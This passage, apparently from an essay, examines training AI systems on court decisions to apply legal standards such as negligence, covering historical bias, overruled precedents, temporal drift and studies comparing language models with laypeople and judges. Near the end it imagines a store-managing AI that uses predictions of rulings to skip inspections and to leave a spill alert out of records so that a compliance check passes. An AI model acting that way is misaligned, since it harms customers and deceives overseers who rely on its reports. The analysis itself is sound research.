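The dispute matters less for a system that forecasts lawsuits. A shopper deciding whether to sue wants to know how likely the judge is to rule for her, and a soft label provides that probability whichever philosopher is right. People lose cases because of which judge they happen to get, and Waldron argues in *Lucky in Your Judge* that no legal system based on enacted law can eliminate this luck. He argues that even judges who followed Dworkin's ideal of integrity would reach different answers. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky came to a similar conclusion about asylum, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports his warning against drastic responses to the disparities between judges.

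The choice of loss has more effect on a system that acts. Suppose 60% of judges would excuse a store that left a spill for ten minutes to serve a queue of customers. If there is a right answer, the system should try to find it, and should look closely at the arguments of the 40% who disagree. If the law leaves the question open, the system may lawfully clean the spill first or serve the queue first, and the store's owner can tell it which to prefer. A reward model trained on soft labels would instead score leaving the spill at 0.6, and a system trained on that score could trade off the missing 0.4 against the store's sales revenue.

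## Past bias and changed law in old decisions

Combining the answers of many judges evens out their individual habits, but it preserves any view that most judges of a period shared. The case-law collections go back to the seventeenth century. A model trained on them would learn from courts that treated people as property and from courts that applied rules that later courts have dropped.

Prejudice and outdated law are different problems. An Illinois judge who denied a shopper any compensation in 1950 because the shopper had been slightly careless applied the law of the day correctly, and the decision misleads only someone who takes it for current law. A judge in 1909 who thought a black man's injury worth less than a white man's was wrong even then. If developers record each decision's date, a model can learn to give old law less weight. Dates help much less with prejudice, some of which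 is recent.

### Whose conduct and whose injuries

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court asked whether a farmer with a badly built haystack had taken the care of "a man of ordinary prudence", and judges wrote about the reasonable man for more than a century. Changing "man" to "person" makes little difference in a spill case, but it can matter a lot when men and women tend to see the same conduct differently. Kerry Ellison, who worked for the US tax agency, received unwanted letters from a colleague and sued for harassment. The trial judge called the colleague's conduct trivial and ended the case. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit reversed and judged the conduct from the viewpoint of a reasonable woman, because it thought a supposedly neutral standard tends to leave out women's experience. A developer who had only the trial judge's ruling would label the letters acceptable.

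Courts have also valued some people's injuries less than others'. In 1909 a New York judge thought a jury had awarded George Griffin, a black railway porter, too much for a false arrest, reasoning that the arrest had hurt Griffin less than it would have hurt a white man. Later courts often estimated lost earnings and life expectancy from tables that separated people by race or sex. In 2008 the federal judge Jack Weinstein refused to use a race-based table for James McMillan, who had been paralysed in a ferry crash.

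Low awards would also distort the Hand formula, since developers need past awards to estimate the loss. Take the store whose extra inspections cost $9 a day and prevent $10 of harm if a fall costs $40,000. If courts had awarded black shoppers $30,000 for the same injuries, a developer who used those awards would put the benefit at $7.50 in a black neighbourhood, and under the formula the store would not be negligent for skipping the inspections there.

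Under the older common law, a married woman could sue only if her husband joined the suit, and the damages went to him. As late as 1910, in *Thompson v. Thompson*, the US Supreme Court held that a wife in the District of Columbia could not sue her husband for assaulting her. Older collections of decisions therefore contain very few rulings on what a husband owed his wife.

### Precedents from slavery disputes

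Enslaved people appear in thousands of American opinions, usually as the property in dispute. Simard (2023), in *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, drew a random sample of 200 such cases decided before 1866. In these cases, slaveholders inherited, gave away and sold enslaved people, and creditors seized them for debt.

Judges still cite slavery cases. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the US Supreme Court overturned the kidnapping conviction of a white man who had seized a black family and forced them into slavery. The Daily Record's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025) reports that 274 later rulings have cited *Prigg*, and that there are more than 7,000 direct citations of slavery precedents. The Citing Slavery Project, which Simard directs at Michigan State University, publishes a database of the old cases and the modern ones that cite them. Simard's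 earlier article, *Citing Slavery*, found that judges use the old cases as authority on contracts, property, evidence, torts and many other subjects, mostly without mentioning that they involved slavery.

Many of these citations concern routine points that a court could have settled the same way in a case that didn't involve slavery. Others are more troubling. John Townshend of Maryland left a will that freed the people he had enslaved, because he believed God would otherwise punish him. His relatives argued that this belief was an insane delusion. In 1848 the state's highest court struck down the will, becoming one of the first American appeals courts to recognize the doctrine that a gift is invalid if it results from such a delusion. Courts across the country still apply the doctrine, and few mention its origin.

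"Insane delusion" is an open-ended standard, so *Townshend* is the kind of case that Nay's method would turn into a training example. The state would be a slaveholder who fears divine punishment, the action would be freeing people in his will, and the assessment would be the court's view that he was deranged. Simard argues that the judges probably worried about slaveholders freeing people, since courts of the time often blocked such attempts and saw free black people as a threat to the social order. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but a model can learn the wrong lesson from the example without any information about the judges' motives.

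Simard used Harvard's citation data to estimate how far such cases reach, counting the decisions that cite a slavery case and the decisions that cite those decisions. Together with the slavery cases themselves, they make up about 18% of all published American decisions, or over 1.2 million of the 6.9 million cases Harvard counts.

The figure measures exposure more than influence, because a judge may cite a 1990 case on one point when that case cited a slavery precedent on a different one. Slavery cases are also not unusually well connected. Simard compared his sample with 200 random cases from the same period and found 27,794 decisions exactly two citations from the ordinary cases, against 19,798 for the slavery cases. The slavery cases had an average of 8.6 direct citations each and the ordinary ones 14, a difference that was not statistically significant. These numbers support Simard's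 point that judges have treated slavery cases as ordinary law.

### Wording, outcomes and missing people

Bias can enter training data through the words judges use, the results they reach, or the absence of some people from the record, and fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, measured bias in the wording of opinions from the US federal appeals courts. A 2019 draft, Ornaghi, Ash and Chen's *Stereotypes in High Stake Decisions*, drew on every opinion those courts published from 1890 to 2013. The researchers measured how closely each judge associated words for men with words about careers, and words for women with words about family. In a simplified version, suppose that 70% of the words for men or women that a judge uses near career words refer to men, compared with 40% near family words. The gap is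 30 points. A judge with figures of 55% and 50% has a gap of five points.

A wide gap might reflect the disputes a judge heard, since few women in cases from 1900 had careers. The researchers therefore checked the measure against judges' votes. Appeals are assigned more or less at random, so judges with wide and narrow gaps hear similar cases, and the researchers also accounted for judges' other characteristics. Judges with more stereotyped wording voted more conservatively in cases about gender. They were also more likely to reverse female trial judges than male ones, and they cited fewer opinions by women.

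Developers can reduce biased wording by rewriting the facts in neutral terms, which they should do anyway so that the description doesn't reveal the result. Removing every offensive passage is less useful. Lawyers' professional rules forbid racial epithets but allow language that reflects unconscious bias, so modern opinions contain few words that a filter would catch. Automatic filters also work badly on old text. Henderson and colleagues ran two filters on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions and found that they agreed very little on the oldest ones. Among civil rights cases, the share of sentences flagged as toxic jumped between 1950 and 1970, probably because the justices were quoting racist laws before striking them down, as they did in *Loving*.

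An opinion can reach a biased result without using loaded words, so neutral wording does not remove the bias. In *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender*, Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues (2021) found that Kenyan judges favoured defendants of their own gender and ethnic group, and noted that studies in richer countries had often found similar favouritism.

To reduce this kind of bias, a developer can give the model pairs of cases that differ only in who the person is. If q₁ and q₂ are the model's probabilities that a store was careless towards a man and a woman who fell in the same way, the developer can add a penalty to the usual loss:

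loss + λ(q₁ − q₂)².

A larger λ pushes the two answers closer together. The method assumes that a person's sex is irrelevant to the result, an assumption the Ninth Circuit rejected in Ellison's case. It also fails where no matching case exists. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway Co.* (1896), a woman miscarried after a streetcar's horses stopped so close that she stood between their heads. New York's highest court denied her compensation because the horses had not touched her. The rule applied equally to men, but no man could have suffered that injury, so swapping the sexes would not show whom the rule hurt most.

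When people are missing from the record, neither rewriting nor swapping helps, so a developer has to find or write cases about them. Those cases won't carry the authority of a court of the time, but that matters little here.

### The same accident before and after a change in the law

A man named Johnson bought a Cadillac from a dealer and was injured when a wheel made of rotten wood collapsed. He sued the manufacturer, and in 1915 the Second Circuit ruled for Cadillac because a manufacturer generally owed no duty of care to anyone who had not bought directly from it.

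Donald MacPherson had a similar accident in his Buick. The company had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson. Judge Cardozo, who later wrote the *Pokora* opinion, reasoned that a carelessly built car is dangerous and that Buick knew the dealer would resell it, so the company owed the buyer reasonable care. Johnson's case came back to the Second Circuit in 1919, and this time the court ruled for him.

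Neither the wheel nor what Cadillac had done to check it changed in those four years. A developer who labelled each ruling by who won would mark the same conduct as acceptable in 1915 and as a possible breach in 1919. The 1915 label would be wrong even for 1915, because the court held that Cadillac owed Johnson no duty, not that selling rotten wheels was acceptable, much as the judge in the M&T case held that the bank was not a fiduciary.

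A change in a defence can have the same effect. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, an injured person whose own carelessness had helped cause the accident got nothing, however careless the other side had been. Illinois courts replaced the rule in 1981 with comparative negligence, which reduces damages by the injured person's share of the blame. A 1986 statute kept the reduction but barred recovery by anyone more than half to blame. The table shows what a shopper with $100,000 of damages would recover from a careless store in Illinois.

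| Year of the fall | Shopper 30% to blame | Shopper 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1983 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| 2020 | $70,000 | Nothing |

The store is equally careless in all six cells. A judge in 1950 who thought the shopper careless could also rule for the store without considering what its staff had done. An old "store won" label is therefore even weaker evidence of the store's care than a recent one.

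A useful record needs the date of the events as well as the date of the ruling, because the ruling date alone isn't enough to identify the law that applied. The 1986 statute covers only accidents after it took effect, so a 1989 opinion about a fall in 1985 follows the 1981 rule.

### Why overruled opinions look valid

When a court overrules an earlier decision, it does so in a new opinion, and the text of the old one stays the same. A developer who downloads both gets them in the same format, and only the later one contains any sign of the overruling.

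Courts often abandon a precedent without saying so. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), New York's highest court had ruled for the maker of a steam boiler that exploded and damaged a neighbour's property. Cardozo wrote in *MacPherson* that the decision had to be confined to its special facts. He did not say that he was overruling it, although it would have been a poor guide to similar cases from then on.

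Legislatures change the law too. In a 2001 case about a shopper who slipped on a piece of banana, the Florida Supreme Court held that once a shopper proved she had slipped on something, the store had to show it had used reasonable care. A 2010 Florida statute again required shoppers to prove that the store knew, or should have known, about the spill. No court had to overrule the 2001 decision, so a program searching later opinions for the word "overruled" would miss the change.

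Commercial services that flag bad precedents miss some of them. *Citing Slavery* describes a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Clarence Thomas cited a Kentucky case about a right to inherit enslaved people. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, had arguably removed the basis of that case, but neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis flagged cases of this kind as questionable.

### Whether models recognize overruled cases

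Models can find a sentence that overrules a case fairly easily, as the test on Casetext's sentences showed. Working out from a whole opinion which cases it overrules is harder. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five language models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each a decision and the later one that expressly overruled it. The models received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and had to name every case it overruled.

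Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71%. The other three models scored between 1% and 33%. Some answers named only one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

| Date of the overruling decision | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 65% | 35% |
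| 1882–1953 | 65 | 72% | 54% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 75% | 82% |

GPT-5 did much worse on older opinions, but its 35% score there comes from only 17 pairs, of which it got six right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was much steadier, so the difficulty of old language can be overcome.

In another test, the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 got 75% right and wrongly said no 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42% right because it answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 questions, even though it had named the right case without help in most of them. Its low score seems to reflect caution more than poor reading. When the researchers asked instead whether the older case had overruled the newer one, both models correctly said no every time, which they could do from the dates alone.

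Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested models on a wider range of treatment. They used 239 examples from Paul Hellyer, who had checked in 2018 how three commercial services labelled later courts' treatment of earlier cases and found many errors. The models chose among five labels: invalidated, criticized or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 79%, but a program that always chose "limited or distinguished" would have got 65%.

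The "invalidated" label matters most here. The model identified 21 of the 30 invalidated cases, and 84% of the cases it labeled invalidated were correct. Demir and Canbaz also weighted errors by severity, counting an invalidated case labeled neutral four times as heavily as one labeled criticized. In one typical mistake, a judge corrected a claimant's reading of a precedent, and the model treated this as narrowing the precedent itself.

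Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Both also gave the model the relevant later case. A developer with a 1915 opinion doesn't know whether such a case exists, and has to check the statutes and every later decision that cites the opinion.

### Training and testing in date order

Developers often hold back a random part of a collection for testing. A model can then score well partly because it has seen other cases from the same years. *EUROPA* (2024) presents a dataset of judgments from the European Union's top court and tests a model that produces the key phrases summarizing each judgment. On phrases that appear in the judgment itself, the model scored 14.1 points higher with a random split than when it was trained on judgments up to 2010 and tested on those from 2016 to 2023.

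The effect on predicting outcomes can be larger. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026, the years since Russia's full-scale invasion. Models predicted from the facts whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. Scores are out of 100 and count the three outcomes equally.

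| Training data | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013, smaller model | 67.2 | 46.9 |
| 2022–2026, smaller model | 69.3 | 60.3 |
| 2008–2013, larger model | 68.2 | 41.0 |
| 2022–2026, larger model | 68.6 | 59.1 |

When trained on the oldest decisions, the larger model scored 27.2 points lower on the newest decisions than on the oldest. Part of the drop occurred because the recent cases were harder for every model. When trained on recent cases, the larger model scored 59.1 on them, so about 18 of the 27 points come from training on old decisions instead of recent ones.

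Models trained on the newest decisions did as well on the oldest decisions as models trained on those. Ovcharov suggests that legal language is additive, meaning that new decisions refer to both old and new law, while old decisions cannot refer to later laws. This is plausible, but the war also changed court procedure and the kinds of dispute people brought, so the results don't isolate the effect of changes in the law. The models were also weak. They could read only 512 tokens, and a simpler word-counting method scored higher in every period. Even that method lost 27.9 points between the oldest and newest decisions, so better models would not necessarily have avoided the problem.

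Ovcharov also trained models on the three periods one after another. The general-purpose models trained from oldest to newest gained 16.5 to 19 points on recent cases and lost nothing on old ones. When trained from newest to oldest, they lost 12 to 14 points on recent cases.

Training in date order doesn't always work well. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) tried it on six classification tasks in *ChronosLex*. It improved predictions about later documents on three of them, but on others the model fitted the latest documents too closely. Methods that protect earlier learning reduced this problem. One, experience replay, mixes a sample of older cases into each new round of training. Another penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier cases. Only two of the six tasks used court rulings, both from the European Court of Human Rights. The other four involved sorting British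 and EU legislation by subject, which is much simpler than judging conduct.

A single cut-off date can mislead if it falls next to a pandemic or a war. Santosh and colleagues therefore tested their models repeatedly, each time training on everything up to one period and testing on the next. For a legal standard, a developer could also test the model around known changes in the law. A model that has learned to use dates should give different answers about the shopper who was 60% to blame in 1983 and 2020, but the same answer in 2010 and 2020.

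### Weighting, marking and deleting

A developer who wants current answers might give recent cases more weight. If the weight of a case halves every h years, a case that is t years old counts

2^(−t/h).

With h at 20 years, *MacPherson*, now 110 years old, would count about one forty-fifth as much as a decision from this year. A 1980 Illinois ruling that denied a careless shopper any compensation would count about a fifth as much as a new decision, or nine times as much as *MacPherson*. Yet *MacPherson* is still good law and the Illinois rule is not, so age is a poor guide to which decisions have lost their force.

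Marking overruled cases is more precise, but mistakes add up in a large collection. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 opinions have lost their force and that a program catches 70% of them, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. It marks 1,400 correctly and misses 600. If it also wrongly marks 1% of the other 98,000, it adds 980 false marks, so about four in ten of its marks are wrong. Demir and Canbaz took their examples from cases that a commercial service had already flagged, so those examples can't be used to estimate how often false marks would occur. Still, checking all 2,380 marks by hand would be far less work than reading 100,000 opinions.

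A label marking outdated law should apply to a single holding, not the whole opinion. An Illinois judge in 1950 might have found a store careless for leaving grease on the floor for an hour, then ruled against the shopper who slipped because she wasn't looking. Illinois has since changed how a shopper's carelessness affects her claim, but it still judges the store's carelessness by the same standard.

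The Bluebook, the standard American guide to legal citation, now calls for a note in parentheses after any citation to a case about enslaved people, even if the case is cited on a point about an ordinary contract. A program can read these notes where judges and scholars include them, and can use the Citing Slavery Project's database to mark older citations. Simard points out that the rule covers only direct citations, so an opinion that relies on a case that relied on *Townshend* carries no note.

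Deleting the old cases would be simpler, but it would make the many later opinions that argue with them harder to understand. Cardozo's opinion in *Pokora* makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know that *Goodman* had required drivers to get out and look. The reasoning in *MacPherson* goes through the earlier New York cases one by one. A developer who removed everything within two citations of a slavery case would lose nearly a fifth of American case law, including, no doubt, many decisions that extended people's rights. Simard concludes that slavery cases are too entwined with the law for their influence to be removed completely, but that lawyers should stop ignoring it.

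The trade-off is less severe if developers use an opinion differently at each stage of training. They can include *Losee* or *Townshend* in pre-training data as history, preferably with a date and a note of what happened later. They can then leave the case's outcome out of the labels that train the reward model, because including it would train the system to act in ways the court approved. They could also label *Townshend* as an example of a court misusing a standard, though that would be the developers' judgment and not a court's.

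### How far the law corrects itself

Nay describes public law as an "up-to-date knowledge base" of values that the public has endorsed. The argument for this is that the legal system can correct its mistakes, since a losing party can appeal, a later court can overrule an earlier one, and a legislature can change the law. New York's highest court abandoned the rule in *Mitchell* in 1961, and Illinois no longer denies all compensation to a shopper who was slightly careless. A developer who follows the latest decisions gets these corrections without having to decide which old rules were unjust. The crowd ratings and company documents that Nay compares with law have no equivalent process.

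Overruling is slow and depends on someone bringing the right case. Zhang and colleagues list 236 overruled Supreme Court cases since 1810, or about one a year, counting only those the Court expressly overruled. No one needs to litigate the inheritance of enslaved people again, so no court has occasion to overrule the Kentucky decision, and judges can still cite it for other points. The wife in *Thompson* lost because she couldn't sue at all, and people in that position have to persuade a legislature instead.

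Appeals can also pass on the prejudice they are supposed to correct. In Ash and colleagues' study, the appeals judges with the most stereotyped wording treated rulings by female judges more harshly than rulings by male judges. Labels that developers take from appeals courts would reproduce that difference, and the usual practice of trusting the higher court would make it worse.

Even a complete correction changes only later decisions. If Illinois courts had decided the same number of shoppers' claims each year and applied the strict rule from 1885 until 1981, opinions under the newer rules would not outnumber the old ones until 2077. Until then, a developer who trained on all the opinions equally would mostly teach the rule Illinois had abandoned.

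The law also doesn't always move in one direction. Illinois courts had compared the two sides' fault once before, from 1858 until the 1880s. For almost a century afterward, the most recent decisions were harsher on injured people than those of the 1860s. A developer who follows the latest law has to accept such reversals. Overriding them requires deciding which rules are unjust, and so gives up the neutrality that attracted Nay to court decisions.

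## How well language models apply standards

Cleaning, dating and labelling old decisions takes a lot of work, which is worth less if language models already apply standards well. Applying a standard well could mean several things. Asked about a spill that has been on a store's floor for ten minutes, a model might predict what most shoppers would think of the store or how a court would rule. A model that ran the store would have to send somebody to mop the floor. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others.

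### Compared with ordinary people

Patel and colleagues at Duke University put 25 questions with numerical answers to 500 people online. One was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia's study of average, ideal and reasonable quantities, and the team wrote the rest. The team asked about half the people for the reasonable amount and the other half for the ideal one. They asked 26 models for the reasonable amount only, 20 times each, for 520 answers per question.

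The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, all of which now have stronger successors.

Overall, the models' answers were fairly close to people's. On two questions, about construction delays and a co-worker's inappropriate comments, the team found no difference with any of its three statistical tests. On 19 of the 25 questions, either the models or the people gave systematically higher numbers, but the gap was usually moderate. Only four questions had a gap so large that a randomly chosen answer from one group exceeded a randomly chosen answer from the other at least 80% of the time.

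Patel and colleagues think the models leaned towards the government and companies. The table shows the median answers they cite.

| Reasonable amount of | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| GPS tracking of a suspect's car without a warrant | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
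| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Time a non-compete agreement can restrict a former employee | 6 months | 12 months |

The evidence for this lean is mixed. Someone who calls a 30% likelihood of further pollution reasonable may be tolerating less pollution rather than trusting the company more. Other answers in the study point the opposite way, since the models tended to let a city charge less for a permit to demonstrate in a park, accept fewer data breaches at a technology company, and allow a builder smaller cost overruns.

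Some of the gaps between the models' answers and laypeople's may also reflect the models' greater knowledge of the law. Federal law generally gives the US government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and the models' median answer was also 90 days. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, which a California statute presumes to be reasonable. Patel and colleagues say the answers to their questions are unlikely to exist in training data, but something close to an answer does exist there for these two.

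The clearest difference was that the models' answers usually varied less than people's. For the price of the park permit, half of people's answers lay within $75 of their median, while at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50. Some uniformity is expected because 20 runs of one model are not 20 different people, but models from six companies also agreed with one another. Patel and colleagues say that the models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule. There were exceptions, such as immigrant detention, where the models' answers varied much more than people's.

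A system that gave every landlord the same figure would be wrong whenever the circumstances mattered. The study can't show whether the models would do this, because its one-line questions contained no facts about the tenant or the repair. The models might have changed their answers if told that a pipe had burst, much as the courts in *Peterson* and *Reid* treated a crowded store and an empty one differently.

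The models' answers were also closer to those of people who were white, male, aged 45 or over, or had a bachelor's degree than to those of other people. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two groups' answers across all 25 questions and equals 1 when the patterns are identical. Similarity was 0.702 for white respondents against 0.686 for others, 0.702 for men against 0.695 for women, 0.706 for people aged 45 or over against 0.691 for younger people, and 0.706 for people with a bachelor's degree against 0.687 for those without one.

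These differences are small. The team found them statistically significant after drawing thousands of simulated sets of answers from the same 250 or so people, a procedure that can make even a tiny difference significant without adding information about other people. When the team looked at each question separately, it found significant differences by gender or education on only three. Patel and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

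### Which facts change a model's answer

A model can give the same average answer as people for different reasons, so a better test is to change one fact and see whether the model's answers and people's answers change in the same way. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested this by repeating three published experiments with language models in place of people. He opened a new session for every case so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He also had the models play invented people, such as a 61-year-old Protestant homeowner who leans Democrat.

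One of the experiments, Jaeger's on custom and cost, varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the missing precaution, and whether the precaution was worth its cost. Participants' answers produced a negligence score on a 21-point scale. Arbel collected 5,529 usable answers from seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how far each change moved the average score.

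| | Precaution common instead of rare | Precaution worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 (not statistically significant) |
| Models playing invented people | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models with no role | 8.50 | 6.75 |

The models gave custom more weight than cost, as people did, although law books teach that custom is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. Arbel argues that a model reciting doctrine would have given cost more weight. But the models overreacted to both facts, especially cost. People gave custom about four and a half times as much weight as cost, while models with no assigned role gave it only about a quarter more. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying which facts matter to people than at judging how much those facts matter.

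The role made a large difference, and developers would not normally tell an AI system that manages a store to answer as an imaginary homeowner. The figures for models with no role may therefore better indicate how a deployed system would weigh these facts. Results also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave cost more weight than custom even when it played a person, while Mistral Medium came close to the human figures on both.

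Jaeger published his experiment in 2021, so its results may be in a model's training data, and fresh sessions don't prevent the model from recalling them. Arbel accepts that he can't completely rule out this kind of leakage.

His other two experiments had similar results. In one, a clerk lies to a customer who is buying something mainly for reward points. People think a lie about the points matters more to the customer than a lie about what the product is, yet they also think the customer consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Seven of eight models reproduced this odd combination, but their consent ratings were much lower than people's in both cases. The other experiment involved a $2.99 fee in the fine print of a contract that a seller had described as free of fees. Like laypeople, all eight models rated a court as more likely to enforce the fee than the customer was to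 have really agreed to it, and rated the fee as unfair. Five models' average ratings were closer to those of laypeople than to those of legally trained people, and the reverse was true for the other three, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Arbel would use such simulations mainly where the legal question is what ordinary people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. He thinks they are least suitable for standards that set out what people ought to do, and he puts the Hand formula in that group. Scholars disagree about which kind of standard reasonable care is.

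### Compared with judges

A developer who follows Nay wants a model that agrees with courts, and judges don't always react to facts as laypeople do. To compare models with judges, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025) reused a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

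The judges' decisions changed with sympathy but not with precedent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed the opposite pattern, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning someone who decides only by applying legal rules.

The figures for judges are uncertain because there were only 31 of them, so each comparison was between groups of about 15 and 16. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4o would ignore sympathetic facts that the law treats as relevant. A war criminal's likable personality has no legal bearing on the appeal. But if a store's employees left a spill because a customer had collapsed, the emergency makes them sympathetic and also helps determine whether they took reasonable care, so a model that disregarded it would be misapplying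 the standard.

A later experiment compared a rule with a standard directly. Participants acted as judges in Wyoming or South Dakota, one of which uses a fixed rule to decide which state's law applies and the other an open-ended standard. They decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a car accident. Human judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, although the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer and stronger than GPT-4o, followed it every time under both. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that he doubted this consistency was purely a strength and asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges.

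The researchers counted any departure from the formally correct answer as an error in following the law, but acknowledged that a judge who departs from it under a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives. An error-free score under a standard could therefore come from a model that applies it well or from one that treats it as a rule. The study also concerned which state's law applies, not whether anyone had been careful, loyal or honest.

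Models are more consistent than judges in sentencing too. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence, and finds that the models' sentences varied significantly less. It measures accuracy against the judges' average sentence. Like a majority label, this benchmark favours a model that always gives a typical answer, and it can't reward a model for recognizing an unusual case.

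Posner, echoing the legal realists, argues that the models are formalist because they learn from the reasons judges publish, which he calls the official story, and have no access to the judges' unpublished motives. If he is right, training on more opinions would probably make a model more formalist.

These experiments test whether models agree with judges on invented cases. Evidence about real rulings is weaker, because the text a model reads often reveals the outcome. In 2023, Nay's best model predicted 78% of his labels, but the same model had generated those labels.

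### Contract terms with a known answer

All of these comparisons must assume that people or judges supply the right answer. Critics of using language models to interpret contracts argue that there is no independent source of legal meaning to check a model against.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real, signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described an event that the term covered. Readers had to predict what the missing term said. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers reached 59%. Several language models, given only the rest of the contract, got 88% right, and they also did well on more than a hundred other contracts.

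The models could have succeeded just by knowing what contracts usually say. To check, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote some contracts so that the remaining text favoured the other party, and the models' predictions changed to match. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of each contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When it was unusual, they were right about 60% of the time, which was still better than every group of people.

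This is the strongest evidence here that general models can work out what people meant but didn't say, which is the problem Nay started from. If the flour contract didn't cover the bakery's ovens burning down, a model could probably supply the term most bakeries and mills would have chosen.

The test is a limited model of real disputes because the parties had in fact agreed on every hidden term. A real contract may have a gap because the parties tried to agree and couldn't, and Arbel and Hoffman exclude gaps that the parties left deliberately. Predicting that a contract probably let the bakery order nothing after a fire also does not settle whether the bakery acted in good faith when it told the mill that orders would continue.

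The results may also depend on how researchers word the question. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models, prompted in various ways, gave the same answers in their test. But they also cite other work by Jonathan Choi, a law professor, who found that models' legal judgements are highly sensitive to prompt wording and the choice of model.

### Why a correct prediction may not lead to correct conduct

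Even if a model could perfectly predict whether a court would find a store careless, it could still make careless decisions when running a store itself.

A prediction test gives the model the relevant facts and the legal question. A model that is reordering stock and scheduling staff for a store might instead receive a report of liquid in aisle five among many other messages. It has to notice that the report raises a question of reasonable care before it can apply what it knows about negligence law. Even a model that would answer the legal question correctly might treat the report as a minor task for the end of the shift.

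Knowing how courts rule also gives a system no reason to obey them, as Nay's critic on the forum pointed out. A system trained to protect profits could use accurate predictions of rulings to work out which inspections nobody would ask about, or to decide to leave the alert out of the store's records.

A model's judgement may also change with its role. In Arbel's experiment, giving models a personality cut the effect of cost on their negligence scores from 6.75 points to 4.41. The instruction "keep labour costs below budget" also gives a model a role, so a developer can't assume the model will weigh precautions as it did when answering neutral questions.

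Infrequent errors also add up. If a system makes the right decision 95% of the time and its errors are independent, then at 20 such decisions a day it will make at least one mistake on about 64% of days (1 − 0.95²⁰). Few store owners would accept a manager who was careless on most days, even though 95% looks excellent as a test score for prediction.

Developers can narrow the gap by using the prediction to constrain what the system does. This works only if the system recognizes which acts to check and describes them accurately. For example, a description that leaves out the unread alert would pass the check.

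### Testing conduct directly

None of the experiments above involved a model doing a job. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of whether AI systems comply with the law in realistic settings, such as whether a system marketing a product avoids fraudulent claims. They also want tests of whether a system can work out which country's or state's law applies to its actions. Models did well on that question in the choice-of-law experiment, but the researchers had asked it directly. *Position*, a 2024 paper that proposes the reasonable person standard as a guide for AI behaviour, recommends using that standard to probe and stress-test models.

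Lee and colleagues and Kang and colleagues trained models on court decisions but tested them only on predicting further judgments, so their results can't show whether such training would change what a system does when it runs a store or a pension fund.

A suitable experiment would test the same model in two ways. In 1,000 simulated shifts, the model would manage a store with a sales target and, at some point, receive an alert about a spill while the staff are busy. In separate sessions, the researchers would describe the same situations neutrally and ask the model whether leaving the spill would be careless.

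| The model's answer when asked separately | Left the spill as manager | Sent someone as manager |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving it would be careless | 160 | 640 |
| Leaving it would be acceptable | 100 | 100 |

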